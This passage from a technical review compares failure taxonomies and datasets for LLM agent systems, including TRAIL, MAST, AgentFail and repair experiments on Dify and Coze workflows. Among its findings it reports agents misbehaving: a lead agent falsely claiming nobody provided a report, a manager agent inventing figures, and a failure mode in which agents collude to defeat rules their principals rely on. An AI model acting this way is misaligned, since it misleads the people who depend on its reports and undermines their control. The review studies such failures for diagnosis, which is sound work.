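The newer GPT-5.4 scored below Gemini 2.5 Pro when it had to read the whole trace, even though Madvil and colleagues left out the traces that were too long for it. It was much better at recognising which kinds of error a trace contained than at locating those errors.

The scores in the 60s need some care, though, because Madvil and colleagues define joint accuracy as the share of *predicted* errors that match a label, which does not directly penalize missed errors. A second model also translated their system's findings into TRAIL categories before scoring.

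The labels also have flaws. In one trace, a model sent a malformed call to a page-scrolling tool at four successive steps. The annotators placed the error in the tool's span for two of the calls and in the model's span for the other two. A method that blamed the model for all four, since it wrote the bad calls, would be marked wrong on two of them. In another trace, a model skipped a planned search and answered from memory, and the annotators labelled the same span with both goal deviation and instruction non-compliance. Some of the 841 errors are therefore one fault labelled twice, and even a perfect diagnostic method would not score 100%.

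### Errors sorted by the part of the agent that failed

*AgentDebug* (Zhu et al., 2025) classifies errors by the part of an agent that went wrong. Its AgentErrorTaxonomy has five categories: memory, reflection (the agent's assessment of its own progress), planning, action and system-level operations. Its dataset, AgentErrorBench, contains labelled failures from GAIA, ALFWorld (a text game of household chores) and WebShop (a simulated online shop).

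With this arrangement, a developer can start by checking what the agent had in its context after a memory error, or the call it wrote after an action error. But the scheme describes only the inside of one agent. The phone agent in the login example may have remembered the username rule and planned sensibly around it, and none of the five parts covers its failure to send a message.

Zhu and colleagues also built a debugging method on the taxonomy. It gets the whole label right 24% more often than the strongest alternative they tested, and its feedback raised task success by a relative 26%. The feedback addresses a specific error in a specific run, so the gain is not evidence that the category names alone would help.

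### Agents that work for different people

MAST and TRAIL come from systems in which all the agents serve the same user. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) study agents with different principals, meaning the people or organisations they act for. A buyer's agent might negotiate with a seller's agent. Each agent has its own files, passwords and instructions, and the agents can interact only by exchanging messages.

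Their taxonomy, published in October 2026, has 20 modes in four groups: discovery and delegation, grounding and consistency, verification, and conduct and fidelity. It is based on more than 2,500 runs across 488 scenarios, too many for a few people to read closely. Software and analysis agents first tagged the traces, the researchers then coded them in repeated passes, and people checked the tags that mattered most.

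Shekkizhar and colleagues also compared agents' claims with their logged actions, which the earlier schemes did not require. In an antitrust task, the lead agent wrote that it had not reviewed an expert report because nobody had provided it. Another agent had the report, but the lead had never contacted that agent. A reader with only the lead's final document would have believed the claim.

The taxonomy drops three MAST modes on the ground that they presuppose a shared process: step repetition, loss of conversation history and conversation reset. Two more, unawareness of termination conditions and task derailment, have no counterpart in the researchers' own mapping, although they do not explain why. Seven modes are new:

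| New mode | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wording-driven discovery | An agent contacts another only if the task names what the other holds |
| Undiscovered capability | An agent reports that it can't do something because one tool refused, although another route would work |
| Confident false missing | An agent declares a document unavailable without asking the agent that has it |
| Inconsistent cross-party record | Two parties file records that disagree where they have to match |
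| Lineage discontinuity | Nobody can trace a filed action back to the instruction that authorised it |
| Collusion against the mechanism | Agents coordinate to defeat rules on which their principals rely |
| Temporal-validity failure | An agent gets wrong when an approval or policy takes effect or lapses |

The other 13 modes have rough equivalents in MAST, but sometimes a behavior that is a fault in MAST is correct here. Withholding information is a fault in MAST, but a seller's agent should keep its lowest acceptable price private, so here the failure is disclosing such information. In one settlement over a broken service agreement, the vendor's agent revealed a confidential finding about the cause of an outage, yet the final agreement passed all ten outcome checks. A dataset that collects only runs with a bad final result would exclude this run.

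Dropping step repetition is harder to defend, because the agents in these runs still repeat themselves. Shekkizhar and colleagues classify this behaviour under "delegation without integration", where they describe agents that keep asking another agent for something after being told it is unavailable, and whole teams that loop and never submit anything.

### One failed run under four schemes

Madvil and colleagues describe a GAIA run that shows how far the schemes differ. The task was to find two airflow figures from tests in a YouTube series. A manager agent handed the search to a search agent, which found nothing relevant and sent malformed calls to the page-scrolling tool. The search agent reported that it could not find the figures and asked for clarification. The manager supplied approximate values anyway, and the final answer was "1325, 1250".

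TRAIL's annotators recorded four errors in this run. The other columns below apply the published definitions to the same events.

| Event | TRAIL | MAST | AgentErrorTaxonomy | Private-state taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search finds nothing relevant | Poor information retrieval | No clear fit | Planning | None |
| The search agent sends malformed tool calls | Formatting error | None | Action | None |
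| It keeps trying after repeated errors | Resource abuse | Step repetition, loosely | Reflection | None |
| The manager answers with invented figures | Hallucination | Ignoring another agent's input; no or incomplete verification | Reflection or planning | Delegation without integration |

Some of these choices are debatable. For example, MAST defines step repetition as redoing *completed* steps, but the scrolling calls never completed. The private-state taxonomy leaves most of the column empty because it excludes ordinary model faults and covers only failures that arise from the separation between agents.

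TRAIL and MAST label the invented figures differently. The TRAIL label describes the text the manager wrote, and a developer who reads "hallucination" might look for a more truthful model. The MAST labels describe how the manager treated the search agent's report, which might lead the developer to add a rule that the manager may give only figures the search agent found.

The run would have failed even with either repair. If the manager had kept to the evidence, it would have replied that it had no figures, which would also have counted as wrong on GAIA. The system could succeed only by finding the numbers, so the root cause probably lies in the search. The four labels do not show whether a better query would have been enough or whether the scrolling tool also had to work. To find out, someone would have to correct the search and run it again.

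### Is step repetition a cause or a symptom?

A critic could make the same complaint about MAST as a whole. Its most frequent mode, "step repetition", describes what a developer sees in the log but does not identify the defect or how to repair it.

Other papers explain repetition in different ways, which supports the complaint. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025), which examined 104 failed runs, attributes endless repetition to a planner that cannot learn from its past errors. *BenchTrace* (2026) describes an agent that moves back and forth between two locations because it lacks an effective exploration strategy. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) classifies the "step loop" as a control flow failure, along with runs that stop too early or fail to stop. Better error handling might fix the planner, but it would not fix a Dify loop whose exit condition can never be true.

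MAST lists step repetition as mode 1.3 and two of its plausible causes as separate modes. An agent may repeat a step because it has lost the part of the conversation in which it did the step (1.4), or because it doesn't recognise that the work is finished (1.5). An annotator who sees only the repetition will use 1.3, while one who looks for the cause may add 1.4 or 1.5. These two modes point towards different repairs.

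Repeated steps add time and expense, but they do not help distinguish failed runs from successful ones in ChatDev, a system whose agents imitate the staff of a software company. Cemri and colleagues found repetition in 20% of each. Some other failure modes are much better indicators of failure. In the IT investigations in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash.

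So the objection is right about diagnosing a single run. A failure mode is a clue, but the developer still has to find the defect that caused it.

The labels are more useful when a developer looks at many runs of the same system. If verification errors recur, the system probably needs a better check, even if each run failed for a different reason. Cemri and colleagues tested this kind of redesign on ChatDev. They had seen agents in junior roles end discussions without the authority to do so, so they rewrote the role instructions to let only the senior agent end them. With the same model and user requests, the success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4%.

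The test covered only 32 tasks, and successes rose from 8 to 11. Even if the new instructions spoiled none of the earlier successes, three changes would all be improvements by chance about one time in eight. The result is encouraging but weak evidence for a whole approach. It also suggests that the most frequent failure mode is not necessarily the one to repair first, since disobeying a role accounts for only 1.5% of the labels across the seven systems.

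In the traces from Shekkizhar and colleagues, no agent fetched a source again to check another agent's factual claim. Agents ran checks when the procedure required them. In one task, a release agent had to compare a model file with its specification before approving it. The file failed the first round with a large numerical difference, and the agent approved it only after later rounds showed no difference. Nobody ran the same task without the required check, so this is not a controlled test, but it fits the idea that a label such as "no re-check" is best read as advice to change the procedure rather than the agent.

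Some taxonomies include that advice. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest a place to intervene for each failure mode, such as the model, the message protocol or the rules of the transaction. *TRACE*, by Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues, instead links each type of failure to a skill the agent lacks, based on about 10,000 runs. That helps people who train models, but people who build workflows on Dify or Coze usually can't retrain the model and have to edit prompts, settings and connections. For these builders, Ma and colleagues sorted the root causes in AgentFail by the repair each one needs.

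## Faults reported by developers and seen in enterprise IT tasks

Bug reports on public software projects often contain both a failure and its repair, because a user describes the problem and a developer then changes the code. A trace shows only the failure. If the code change works, it is good evidence of the cause. Bug reports also cover faults that produce no trace, such as a framework that will not install.

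### Separate lists for faults, symptoms and causes

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, studied 40 open-source agent projects written in Python. They collected closed issues and merged pull requests, then used keyword filters and GPT-4.1 to narrow the collection to 13,602 items. From these they drew a sample of 385, keeping the proportions of frameworks, libraries, tools and applications the same.

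Two of the researchers coded the sample in batches of 25 and met after each batch to settle disagreements. They recorded the type of fault, the symptom and the root cause separately. In one report, agents built with Microsoft's AutoGen framework could not reach their model. The requests contained a time-out setting that a new version of OpenAI's client software no longer supported, so the researchers classed the root cause as an unstable model interface.

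| List | Entries | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|
| Fault types | 34, in 14 categories | Categories: dependencies and environment (72 faults), input interpretation (59), interaction with the language model (48) |
| Symptoms | 12 | Data and validation errors (22.7%), runtime execution errors (19.3%), unhandled exceptions (12.8%) |
| Root causes | 12 | Data schema mismatches (28.0%), dependency drift (21.9%), state management complexity (14.1%) |

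A schema mismatch occurs when one component sends data in a form the next does not expect. Dependency drift is a change in an outside library. State management covers the information a system keeps between steps, which different components may read or update inconsistently. The percentages are shares of 352 symptoms and 361 causes, not of all 385 faults.

Shah and colleagues then searched for labels that tend to occur together. The confidence of a rule "symptom → cause" is the share of reports with that symptom that also have that cause. The two strongest rules of this kind both lead to dependency drift:

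- Dependency installation errors → dependency drift: 26 of 28 reports, a confidence of 0.93.
- Build errors → dependency drift: 18 of 32 reports, a confidence of 0.56.

Neither would surprise a developer. It is more useful to know that state management was the cause in 12 of 24 reports of agents repeating themselves, breaking their role or losing context, compared with 14.1% of causes overall. It is a sensible place to look first for these faults, though half of the reports had other causes.

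Runtime execution errors, in which a workflow halts or ends unexpectedly, are harder to interpret. The two fault types most clearly linked to them account for only 21 of the 68 cases. Shah and colleagues explain that faults from many components become visible only when execution breaks down, often several steps later. Their rules also reflect the labelling choices of the two people who assigned both the symptoms and the causes to the reports.

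To check the taxonomy, the researchers asked 145 developers to rate how relevant each fault type was, from 1 to 5. The mean rating was 3.97, and 122 said the list broadly matched their experience. This supports the list of fault types, but the developers did not check whether the researchers had identified the right cause in any particular report. Some developers also described failures that the list covered poorly, including misunderstandings between agents and workflows that wait forever for human approval.

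### Bugs in the wiring of a workflow

Flowise and Langflow are low-code platforms similar to Dify. *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 861 reports from 13 frameworks, including these two. The researchers classified 783 of the reports as workflow bugs, with 154 from Flowise and 59 from Langflow. They derived six categories from a smaller set of 31 reports.

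| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Stalled and runaway workflows | Two agents pass work back and forth with no route to the end |
| Broken data handoffs | A node sends a type of message that no later node accepts |
| Misrouted dispatch | A router names a node that does not exist |
| Corrupted shared state | Parallel nodes write to the same place and one result disappears |
| Unwired subflows | A nested workflow never receives a required input |
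| Role and interrupt violations | A request for human approval comes before there is anything to approve |

About a quarter of the bugs are visible from the arrangement of nodes and connections alone, while the rest also depend on how the nodes behave. For example, two parallel nodes can safely write to the same place if the workflow has a rule for merging their results.

One workflow ran up a $47,000 bill before anyone noticed, because its verifying agent always sent work back to its analysing agent. The framework had accepted this design without an error. The trace would show endless repetition, but the defect was a missing connection. Chen, Li and colleagues built APSIS, a tool that looks for such defects before a workflow runs. On a test set of 135 buggy workflows and their repaired versions, 91% of its warnings were correct and it found 84% of the bugs.

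The researchers counted a bug only if the workflow's structure or declared behaviour differed between the broken and repaired versions, and they excluded problems with configuration, the computing environment and model quality. The figures therefore do not measure how often bad wiring causes failures in general.

Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, started with a much broader set of 22,848 closed issues from 21 projects. They used a model to pick out 2,335 that seemed to concern multi-agent systems and kept 944 after a manual review. Of these, 94 came from Flowise. Problems with orchestration and execution were the largest category, at 22.0%, followed by memory and state at 14.7%. Another 13.2% were requests for new features, not faults.

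In one Flowise report, a chain of agents running in version 2.2.7 stopped after the first agent. An annotator with only the trace might label this premature termination and suspect the agent's instructions. A developer who also knows the version number can check whether a change in the platform caused it.

The categories overlap, so small differences between their shares mean little. Rehman and colleagues use one AutoGen report, about a workflow that broke after an upgrade, to illustrate both implementation and integration issues.

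Other studies focus on frameworks for programmers. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) analyses 409 fixed bugs from LangChain, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and SmolAgents, but excludes fixes that affect only peripheral tools such as AutoGen Studio, a visual builder. *When Agents Fail* (2026) adds discussions from developer forums, starting from 2,929 posts. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) finds that problems with programming interfaces cause several symptoms, which fits the difficulty of diagnosing runtime errors in Shah and colleagues' sample.

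There is less direct evidence from Dify, Coze and n8n. AgentFail includes 14 community cases. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026) examines how people design n8n workflows, not the bugs they report. It identifies 684 workflows with error handling connected to a model node. The developers of these workflows more often let the workflow continue, retry or preserve the output than build a dedicated error workflow. Letting a workflow continue can hide the error, as a default value can in Dify.

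### What bug reports miss and what they catch

A wrong answer that raises no error is recorded in a bug tracker only if someone notices it and blames the software. One developer in the survey by Shah and colleagues described many failures as "cases where the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong". Rehman and colleagues classified only 20 of their 944 issues as correctness problems. That count is probably a poor guide to how often agents give wrong answers, because a user who spots one may rewrite the prompt instead of reporting it.

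Bug reports also over-represent problems that someone solved. Studies that require a confirmed fix leave out failures that developers never understood, which may be the hardest to trace.

Bug reports reveal causes that may not be visible in a trace. Infrastructure and reliability faults were the largest of the four groups in the sample from Shah and colleagues, with 155 cases. Many of these would have stopped a benchmark run from starting. Other faults produce behaviour that looks like an agent's mistake. In Langflow, a bad run configuration executed the whole pipeline several times and duplicated its tool calls. In Agno, another agent framework, duplicate tool calls came from a mismatch with how the model provider streams replies. An annotator using MAST could label both as step repetition, although neither resulted from an agent's decision.

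### MAST on IT incidents

*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures in 310 traces from ITBench, a set of simulated IT problems, using MAST's 14 failure modes. The agent had to find the cause of an outage from alerts, logs and other records. *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, from the same IBM group, compares the failure modes in successful and failed runs.

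| Model | Traces | Mean recall | Modes per failed run | Incorrect verification in failed runs | In successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi-K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 | 94% | 50% |

Recall is the share of the true causes that the agent named. The weaker models' failed runs contained more failure modes, which Sebin and colleagues interpret as a cascade in which an early reasoning error leads to others. That is plausible, but a count of failure modes does not show their order or whether one caused another. A long, difficult investigation also gives an agent more chances to make unrelated mistakes.

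These runs used a single agent with tools, so they are weak evidence about failures between agents. The group shares that *Think Locally, Explain Globally* gives for its IT traces also match MAST's original figures to the decimal, so they should not be taken as a separate result for IT work.

### Modes that also occur in successful runs

A failure mode that occurs in successful runs is not enough on its own to make a run fail. In a failed run, it may have been harmless, and another mistake may have caused the failure. It may also do damage only when combined with another mistake, as the missed check did in the hotel example.

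As in ChatDev, step repetition was not a sign of failure here. It appeared in 71% of Gemini 3 Flash's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. An agent investigating an outage may reasonably query the same measurement twice to see whether a service is recovering, so suppressing every repeated query might make the agent worse.

Incorrect verification is a much better warning sign, but it still does not identify the cause. Suppose 75 of 100 Gemini runs succeed. At the rates in the table, about 27 runs would contain incorrect verification, and roughly four in ten of those would still succeed. Sebin and colleagues call the mode "fatal" in one passage but list it among the recoverable modes in another.

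When an agent confidently submits a wrong diagnosis, its final check has, in hindsight, failed almost by definition. That check may have been the last chance to rescue the run, but something earlier produced the wrong diagnosis. Requiring outside evidence before the agent can finish, as Sebin and colleagues recommend, could stop it from submitting a wrong diagnosis without helping it find the right one.

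*Think Locally, Explain Globally* has stronger evidence about that earlier stage. Its agents often never examined the faulty component or never retrieved the relevant evidence, but they seldom ignored evidence once they had it. The researchers then reordered the investigation, without adding information, so that paths from the symptoms to the true cause came first. This improved the rate at which agents were right in most of their repeated runs by 14–70%, depending on the model. Because only the order changed, this is better evidence of a cause than a comparison of labels. However, the researchers needed to know the answer to choose the order, so the experiment tests the diagnosis but doesn't give developers a repair they could use.

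### Which team has to make the repair

Wang and colleagues, in their survey of agent operations, group root causes by the team that would have to fix them. The operations team would fix system causes, machine-learning engineers would fix model causes, and the people who write the agents' instructions and control logic would fix orchestration causes. The same visible problem can have a cause in any of these three groups.

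| Cause | A tool call fails because… | The reasoning goes wrong because… |
|---|---|---|
| System | the outside service is down | the document store supplies outdated text |
| Model | the model writes a parameter in the wrong format | the model invents a fact |
| Orchestration | the agent's code misreads the tool's reply | the prompt is ambiguous |

This division gives developers a reason not to blame the model for every failure. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, GPT-5.1 scored 8.6% on naming the faulty component in at least two of three runs when it controlled the investigation. When a fixed program controlled the search and the model judged one component at a time, the score was 86.1%. The same model could do the work under a different design, so retraining it would not have been a sensible first repair.

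Model causes and orchestration causes are harder to separate than the survey suggests. In a CrewAI report that Rehman and colleagues discuss, a manager agent sent a structured record to a tool that expected plain text. The survey classifies wrongly formatted parameters as a model cause, but the developer who reported the problem proposed a fixed message format, which is a change to the orchestration. Such cases may be common, since data schema mismatches were the most frequent root cause in Shah and colleagues' sample.

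On a low-code platform, the responsible teams may also work for different companies. The person who built the workflow may have to work around a defect that only the platform's developers or the model's provider can fix.

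## AgentFail: labelled failures from Dify and Coze workflows

AgentFail sorts root causes by whether the repair belongs in a single agent, the workflow's layout or the platform that runs the workflow. Its cases come from Dify and Coze, which the bug-report studies barely cover. Ma and colleagues released the dataset in September 2025. Their revised paper, *Demystifying the Lifecycle of Failures in Platform Orchestrated Agentic Workflows* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2026), adds experiments on finding and repairing the faults.

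### Ten workflows and 307 failures

Ma and colleagues chose ten workflows, some of them platform templates and others designed by users. They ran these on 1,387 test inputs and collected 293 failed runs. They took another 14 failures from users' public reports.

| Workflow | Structure | Test inputs | Failed test runs | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dify: code generation | Looping | 163 | 21 (13%) | 2 |
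| Dify: program repair | Looping | 100 | 62 (62%) | 0 |
| Dify: product questions | Branching | 100 | 17 (17%) | 1 |
| Dify: travel assistant | Parallel | 180 | 31 (17%) | 1 |
| Dify: deep research | Hybrid | 182 | 26 (14%) | 1 |
| Coze: product questions | Hybrid | 100 | 34 (34%) | 3 |
| Coze: travel assistant | Parallel | 180 | 28 (16%) | 3 |
| Coze: market research | Serial | 100 | 29 (29%) | 1 |
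| Coze: deep research | Serial | 182 | 25 (14%) | 2 |
| Coze: industry analysis | Parallel | 100 | 20 (20%) | 0 |

About 21% of the test runs failed. The program-repair workflow accounts for a fifth of the dataset, so its particular weaknesses affect every overall figure.

Some inputs came from public benchmarks, such as SWE-bench for program repair. The researchers wrote others and tried to reach every branch of a workflow, including those that handle errors. For the product assistants, they also reworded questions from the knowledge base to test whether the workflow still interpreted them correctly. Inputs like these are good for finding faults, but the failure rates probably differ from those in everyday use.

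Travel plans, research reports and market or industry analyses account for 167 of the 307 failures, or 54%. Most are kinds of task for which Ma and colleagues used four models as judges. Under their published prompt for industry reports, each judge gives six scores from 1 to 5, on qualities such as depth and use of evidence, but the prompt includes no pass mark. Some of the "failures" may therefore be reports that the judges rated as shallow, in which no node made a definite mistake. An annotator would still have to name a root cause, and could easily choose "the model's reasoning was too weak".

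### Three annotators and two kappa values

AgentFail's records include the workflow's prompts and settings, so annotators could check whether a prompt contained an instruction instead of guessing from the output. Three annotators first worked alone, naming the decisive error and root cause of each failure and marking whether they were certain. They then discussed the uncertain cases, reviewed one another's labels and settled the remaining differences.

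Before the discussions, kappa was 0.85 and disagreement rates between annotators ranged from 7.3% to 22.6%. Kappa was 1.0 after the discussions, but only the earlier value measures independent agreement, because kappa would also have reached 1.0 if one annotator had persuaded the other two to accept a wrong label.

A kappa of 0.85 is high for this kind of work and far above the MAST annotators' first score. Access to the workflow's settings may have made the AgentFail cases easier to label. The figure is hard to interpret, though, because Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, but Ma and colleagues report a single value for three. They also don't specify whether it measures agreement on the faulty step, the root cause or both.

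### Sixteen root causes and their repairs

The annotators used grounded theory, as the MAST researchers did, and arrived at 16 root causes. For eight of these, Ma and colleagues describe a repair they tried. Most of the other repairs in the table come from *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a repair tool called FlowFixer.

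| Level | Root cause | What it covers | Matching repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Tool or action planning error | Wrong tool, or actions in an unreasonable order | Add constraints to the prompt |
| | Response format error | Output that is invalid or that software can't parse | Force structured output, check it with a code node and ask again if it fails |
| | Response content deviation | Output that ignores the prompt, strays off topic or repeats itself | Compare the output with the request and ask for a correction |
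| | Knowledge or reasoning limitation | Missing knowledge, weak reasoning or false conclusions | Use a stronger or more specialised model |
| | Poor prompt design | No explicit output format, an unclear role or missing examples | Rewrite the prompt from a standard template |
| | Language or encoding issue | Symbols, emojis or incompatible character encodings | Convert the text to one encoding first |
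| | Tool invocation or retrieval error | A failed tool call or document search inside the agent | Check formats and align the interface |
| Workflow | Missing input verification | No check that a variable exists and has the right form | Add the check |
| | Unreasonable node dependency | A node relies on data that is not available | Rearrange the nodes and their tasks |
| | Loops and deadlocks | Agents call each other in a circle without end | Restructure the workflow |
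| | Faulty conditional judgement | A condition sends the work down the wrong path | Restructure the workflow |
| | Improper task decomposition | Parallel parts duplicate or contradict one another | Restructure the workflow |
| | Context conflict | Conversation histories or intermediate results do not match | State each context explicitly and keep it separate |
| | Cross-agent tool or interface mismatch | One agent's data format is unreadable to the next | None listed |
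| Platform | Network and resource fluctuation | Slow connections or too little computing power | Switch to a backup model |
| | Service unavailability | A model service, outside interface or the platform is unstable | Make the run more robust, for instance with retries |

Ma, Wang and colleagues say they use 16 root causes but list only 15, omitting interface mismatch. Their recommended repair for failed tool calls, aligning the interface, would also suit this mismatch.

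Ma and colleagues criticise MAST's "step repetition" for describing a symptom, but some of their own categories do the same. "Response format error" describes a node's output, which may be wrong because the prompt didn't specify a format. The taxonomy lists a missing output format under "poor prompt design", so one failure can fit both labels. An annotator who chose the first label would recommend a validation node, while one who chose the second would recommend a better prompt. Either repair might make the run succeed, but the validation node would leave the defective prompt in place and require a second model call whenever the format was wrong.

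### How common each cause is

The two largest categories are knowledge or reasoning limitations and poor prompt design. Each has more than 50 cases, so together they make up at least a third of the dataset. Bad formats and content that departs from the prompt are also frequent. At the workflow level, the most common causes are missing input checks and unreasonable dependencies, while loops and badly divided tasks are rare. Platform causes are the smallest group.

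Dify and Coze have broadly similar distributions. Unreasonable dependencies are more common on Coze, which Ma and colleagues attribute to two very long serial workflows, for market research and deep research. Failures also differed by task. For example, product assistants had more format and retrieval errors, while travel assistants had more encoding problems and unreasonable dependencies.

Ten workflows are too few to separate these influences. Both travel assistants have a parallel structure, both software workflows loop, and both serial workflows run on Coze. A fault common in travel planning could result from the task, the parallel structure or the way two people built their workflows.

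The dominance of agent-level causes also depends on how the researchers found the failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares 397 failure records from the research literature with 1,196 from GitHub. The literature records emphasise planning, reasoning and knowledge, while the GitHub records concentrate on execution, tools, interfaces and infrastructure. AgentFail resembles the literature records. Its researchers gave difficult inputs to workflows that could already run, a method more likely to expose weak reasoning than installation faults.

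### Checking the labels by repairing the workflows

To test the labels, Ma and colleagues took failures with the most frequent root causes and tried both the repair that matched each label and repairs meant for other causes. If the label is right, the matching repair should work best.

The matching repair fixed 90.1% of failures labelled as format errors, 95.6% of those labelled as content deviations and 96.3% of those labelled as encoding issues. These results support the labels more strongly than a kappa value would, because the annotators could all have agreed on a cause even if repairing it had no effect.

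Some of these runs would have succeeded without any repair. When Luan and colleagues reran failed runs unchanged, about a third did not fail in the same way again. But random variation between runs should help matching and non-matching repairs about equally, so it does not explain why matching repairs did better.

The harder problem is that some repairs work whatever the cause. A node that rejects malformed output and calls the model again can remove a format error caused by a vague prompt, a weak model or an unusual input. Ma and colleagues also found that switching to a better model, the repair for weak reasoning, sometimes fixed failures labelled as format errors. They suggest that some types of failure share underlying causes. Or the stronger model may handle a bad prompt better, in which case the prompt is still defective and the failures may return if the developer later switches to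 a cheaper model.

### Defects that stop a run and defects that spoil the answer

Ma and colleagues also introduced each of the 16 defects into the workflows, one at a time, by altering a prompt, adding a wrong condition or switching off an input check. They kept everything else the same and measured how often the run stopped and how often it finished with a poor result.

| Planted defect | Run stops | Run finishes with a poor result |
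|---|---|---|
| Tool or action planning error | 32.5% | 47.2% |
| Response format error | 78.3% | 11.2% |
| Response content deviation | 14.6% | 68.1% |
| Knowledge or reasoning limitation | 2.1% | 72.5% |
| Poor prompt design | 5.3% | 84.8% |
| Language or encoding issue | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Tool invocation or retrieval error | 72.4% | 12.5% |
| Missing input verification | 51.2% | 21.8% |
| Unreasonable node dependency | 67.9% | 9.4% |
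| Loops and deadlocks | 65.4% | 6.7% |
| Faulty conditional judgement | 41.8% | 29.6% |
| Improper task decomposition | 18.2% | 50.5% |
| Context conflict | 11.7% | 55.9% |
| Cross-agent tool or interface mismatch | 76.2% | 10.3% |
| Network and resource fluctuation | 84.9% | 4.7% |
| Service unavailability | 88.1% | 3.2% |

Format errors mostly stop the run because the next node can't parse its input. A bad prompt usually produces text that later nodes can parse, so the run continues and the only sign of the defect is a poor answer.

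The two most common root causes in AgentFail, weak reasoning and poor prompts, almost never stopped a run in this experiment. Of the failures that followed a planted prompt defect, about 94% were completed runs with a poor result. A developer who investigates only runs interrupted by an error would miss nearly all of these failures.

The total failure rates are less useful because they depend on how badly the researchers damaged each workflow. They range from 67.6% for context conflicts to 91.3% for an unavailable service (Ma and colleagues print 90.3%, but their two components add up to 91.3%). Removing a whole set of instructions will do more harm than removing one example, but both count as poor prompt design. The table therefore can't reliably show which defects are most harmful in practice.

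### Naming the cause from a log

In September 2025, Ma and colleagues tested six models on naming the root cause, using Zhang and colleagues' three procedures for showing a log to a model. In half of the tests, the prompt included the taxonomy with its definitions.

| Model | Whole log, no taxonomy | Step by step, no taxonomy | Whole log, with taxonomy | Step by step, with taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
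| GPT-4o | 9.6% | 11.5% | 27.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.8% | 11.0% | 24.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11.7% | 12.0% | 30.2% | 31.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.3% | 8.9% | 24.6% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 8.3% | 8.5% | 24.4% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.1% | 13.0% | 30.0% | 33.6% |

Scores ranged from 8.3% to 13.0% without the taxonomy and from 24.1% to 33.6% with it. Reading step by step was slightly better for every model, and binary search never beat it. All six models date from 2024 or 2025 and have since been replaced by much stronger ones, so the scores are little guide to what a model could do in December 2026. The difference between prompts with and without the taxonomy is more likely to hold for newer models.

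Ma and colleagues conclude that the taxonomy guides the models' reasoning. It also makes the test easier by turning an open question into a multiple-choice one. A model without the list might describe the fault correctly in words that do not match any of the 16 labels. A model with the list would be right about 6% of the time by guessing at random, and at least 17% of the time by always giving the most common label, which covers more than 50 of the 307 cases. The best score is a modest 33.6%, at most about twice what a model would get by always giving that label.

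### What a known location and cause are worth

The revised paper separates finding the faulty node from explaining the fault. The model identified the faulty node in 46.3% of cases. Adding a replay step, which reruns the workflow with a suspected node's output corrected, raised this to 65.8%.

The replay step depends on an oracle that supplies the output the node should have produced. Researchers with a labelled dataset can provide one, but a developer with a failed workflow usually does not know what each node should have written, so 65.8% is an optimistic estimate for practical debugging.

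Ma, Xie and colleagues then gave the model different amounts of help with naming the cause.

| Information given to the model | Correct root cause |
|---|---|
| Neither location nor taxonomy | 9.6% |
| Location only | 22.8% |
| Taxonomy only | 27.4% |
| Location and taxonomy | 45.6% |

The first and third scores are identical to GPT-4o's whole-log scores from 2025, so these results probably come from GPT-4o and are just as dated. Location alone adds about 13 percentage points and the taxonomy alone about 18. Together they add 36, more than the sum of their separate gains.

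Even so, the model named the wrong cause more than half the time when it was given the node and a list of possible causes. Accuracy would be lower without the node. If finding the node and naming the cause succeed independently, a method that scores 65.8% on the first and 45.6% on the second would get both right in about 30% of cases.

The repair experiment tested how much a correct diagnosis helps. Four model-based "experts" worked in sequence, each handling one stage of the repair. The researchers varied the information given to these experts, then reran each repaired workflow on inputs it had previously handled correctly.

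| What the repair team knew | Failures repaired | Previously passing inputs that now failed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither location nor cause | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Location | 34.9% | 8.4% |
| Location and root cause | 66.8% | 2.8% |

The team repaired four times as many failures with a full diagnosis as without one, and caused about a fifth as much damage. The same team made the repairs each time, so the difference comes from the information it had. This is the best evidence in AgentFail that tracing root causes is worth the effort.

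On a workflow with 100 passing inputs, an unguided repair would break about 14 of them and a fully guided one about 3. Breaking three inputs to fix one would do more harm than good, unless the repaired defect was also causing other failures. Some of the new failures may be due to chance, because an unchanged workflow can also fail on an input it handled before. Ma, Xie and colleagues report no reruns of the unchanged workflows to measure this. They also calculate that 1,080 inputs had passed by subtracting all 307 failures from the 1,387 test inputs. The number should be 1,094, because 14 of the failures came from users rather than the test inputs, but the difference hardly affects the result.

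A diagnosis mattered more for some defects than for others. The team could often repair format and encoding faults without being told the location or cause. Prompt defects were much harder to repair without knowing the cause, presumably because a prompt can be wrong in many ways and the log does not show which instruction is missing. Most workflow-level defects took more attempts to repair, and the repairs succeeded less often, because changing one connection affects the nodes after it. Missing input checks were the exception, because the team only had to add a check.

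Ma, Xie and colleagues found that some repairs failed because teams settled on a wrong idea and made few or no further attempts. Others failed because the repair model was not capable enough, or because the platform did not let an ordinary developer make the necessary change.

### FlowFixer: writing down what each node should do

A log records what a node did, but a diagnosis also requires an idea of what it should have done. FlowFixer, which Ma, Wang and colleagues published in July 2026, uses a language model to write those expectations down as rules that a program can check. It works in six stages:

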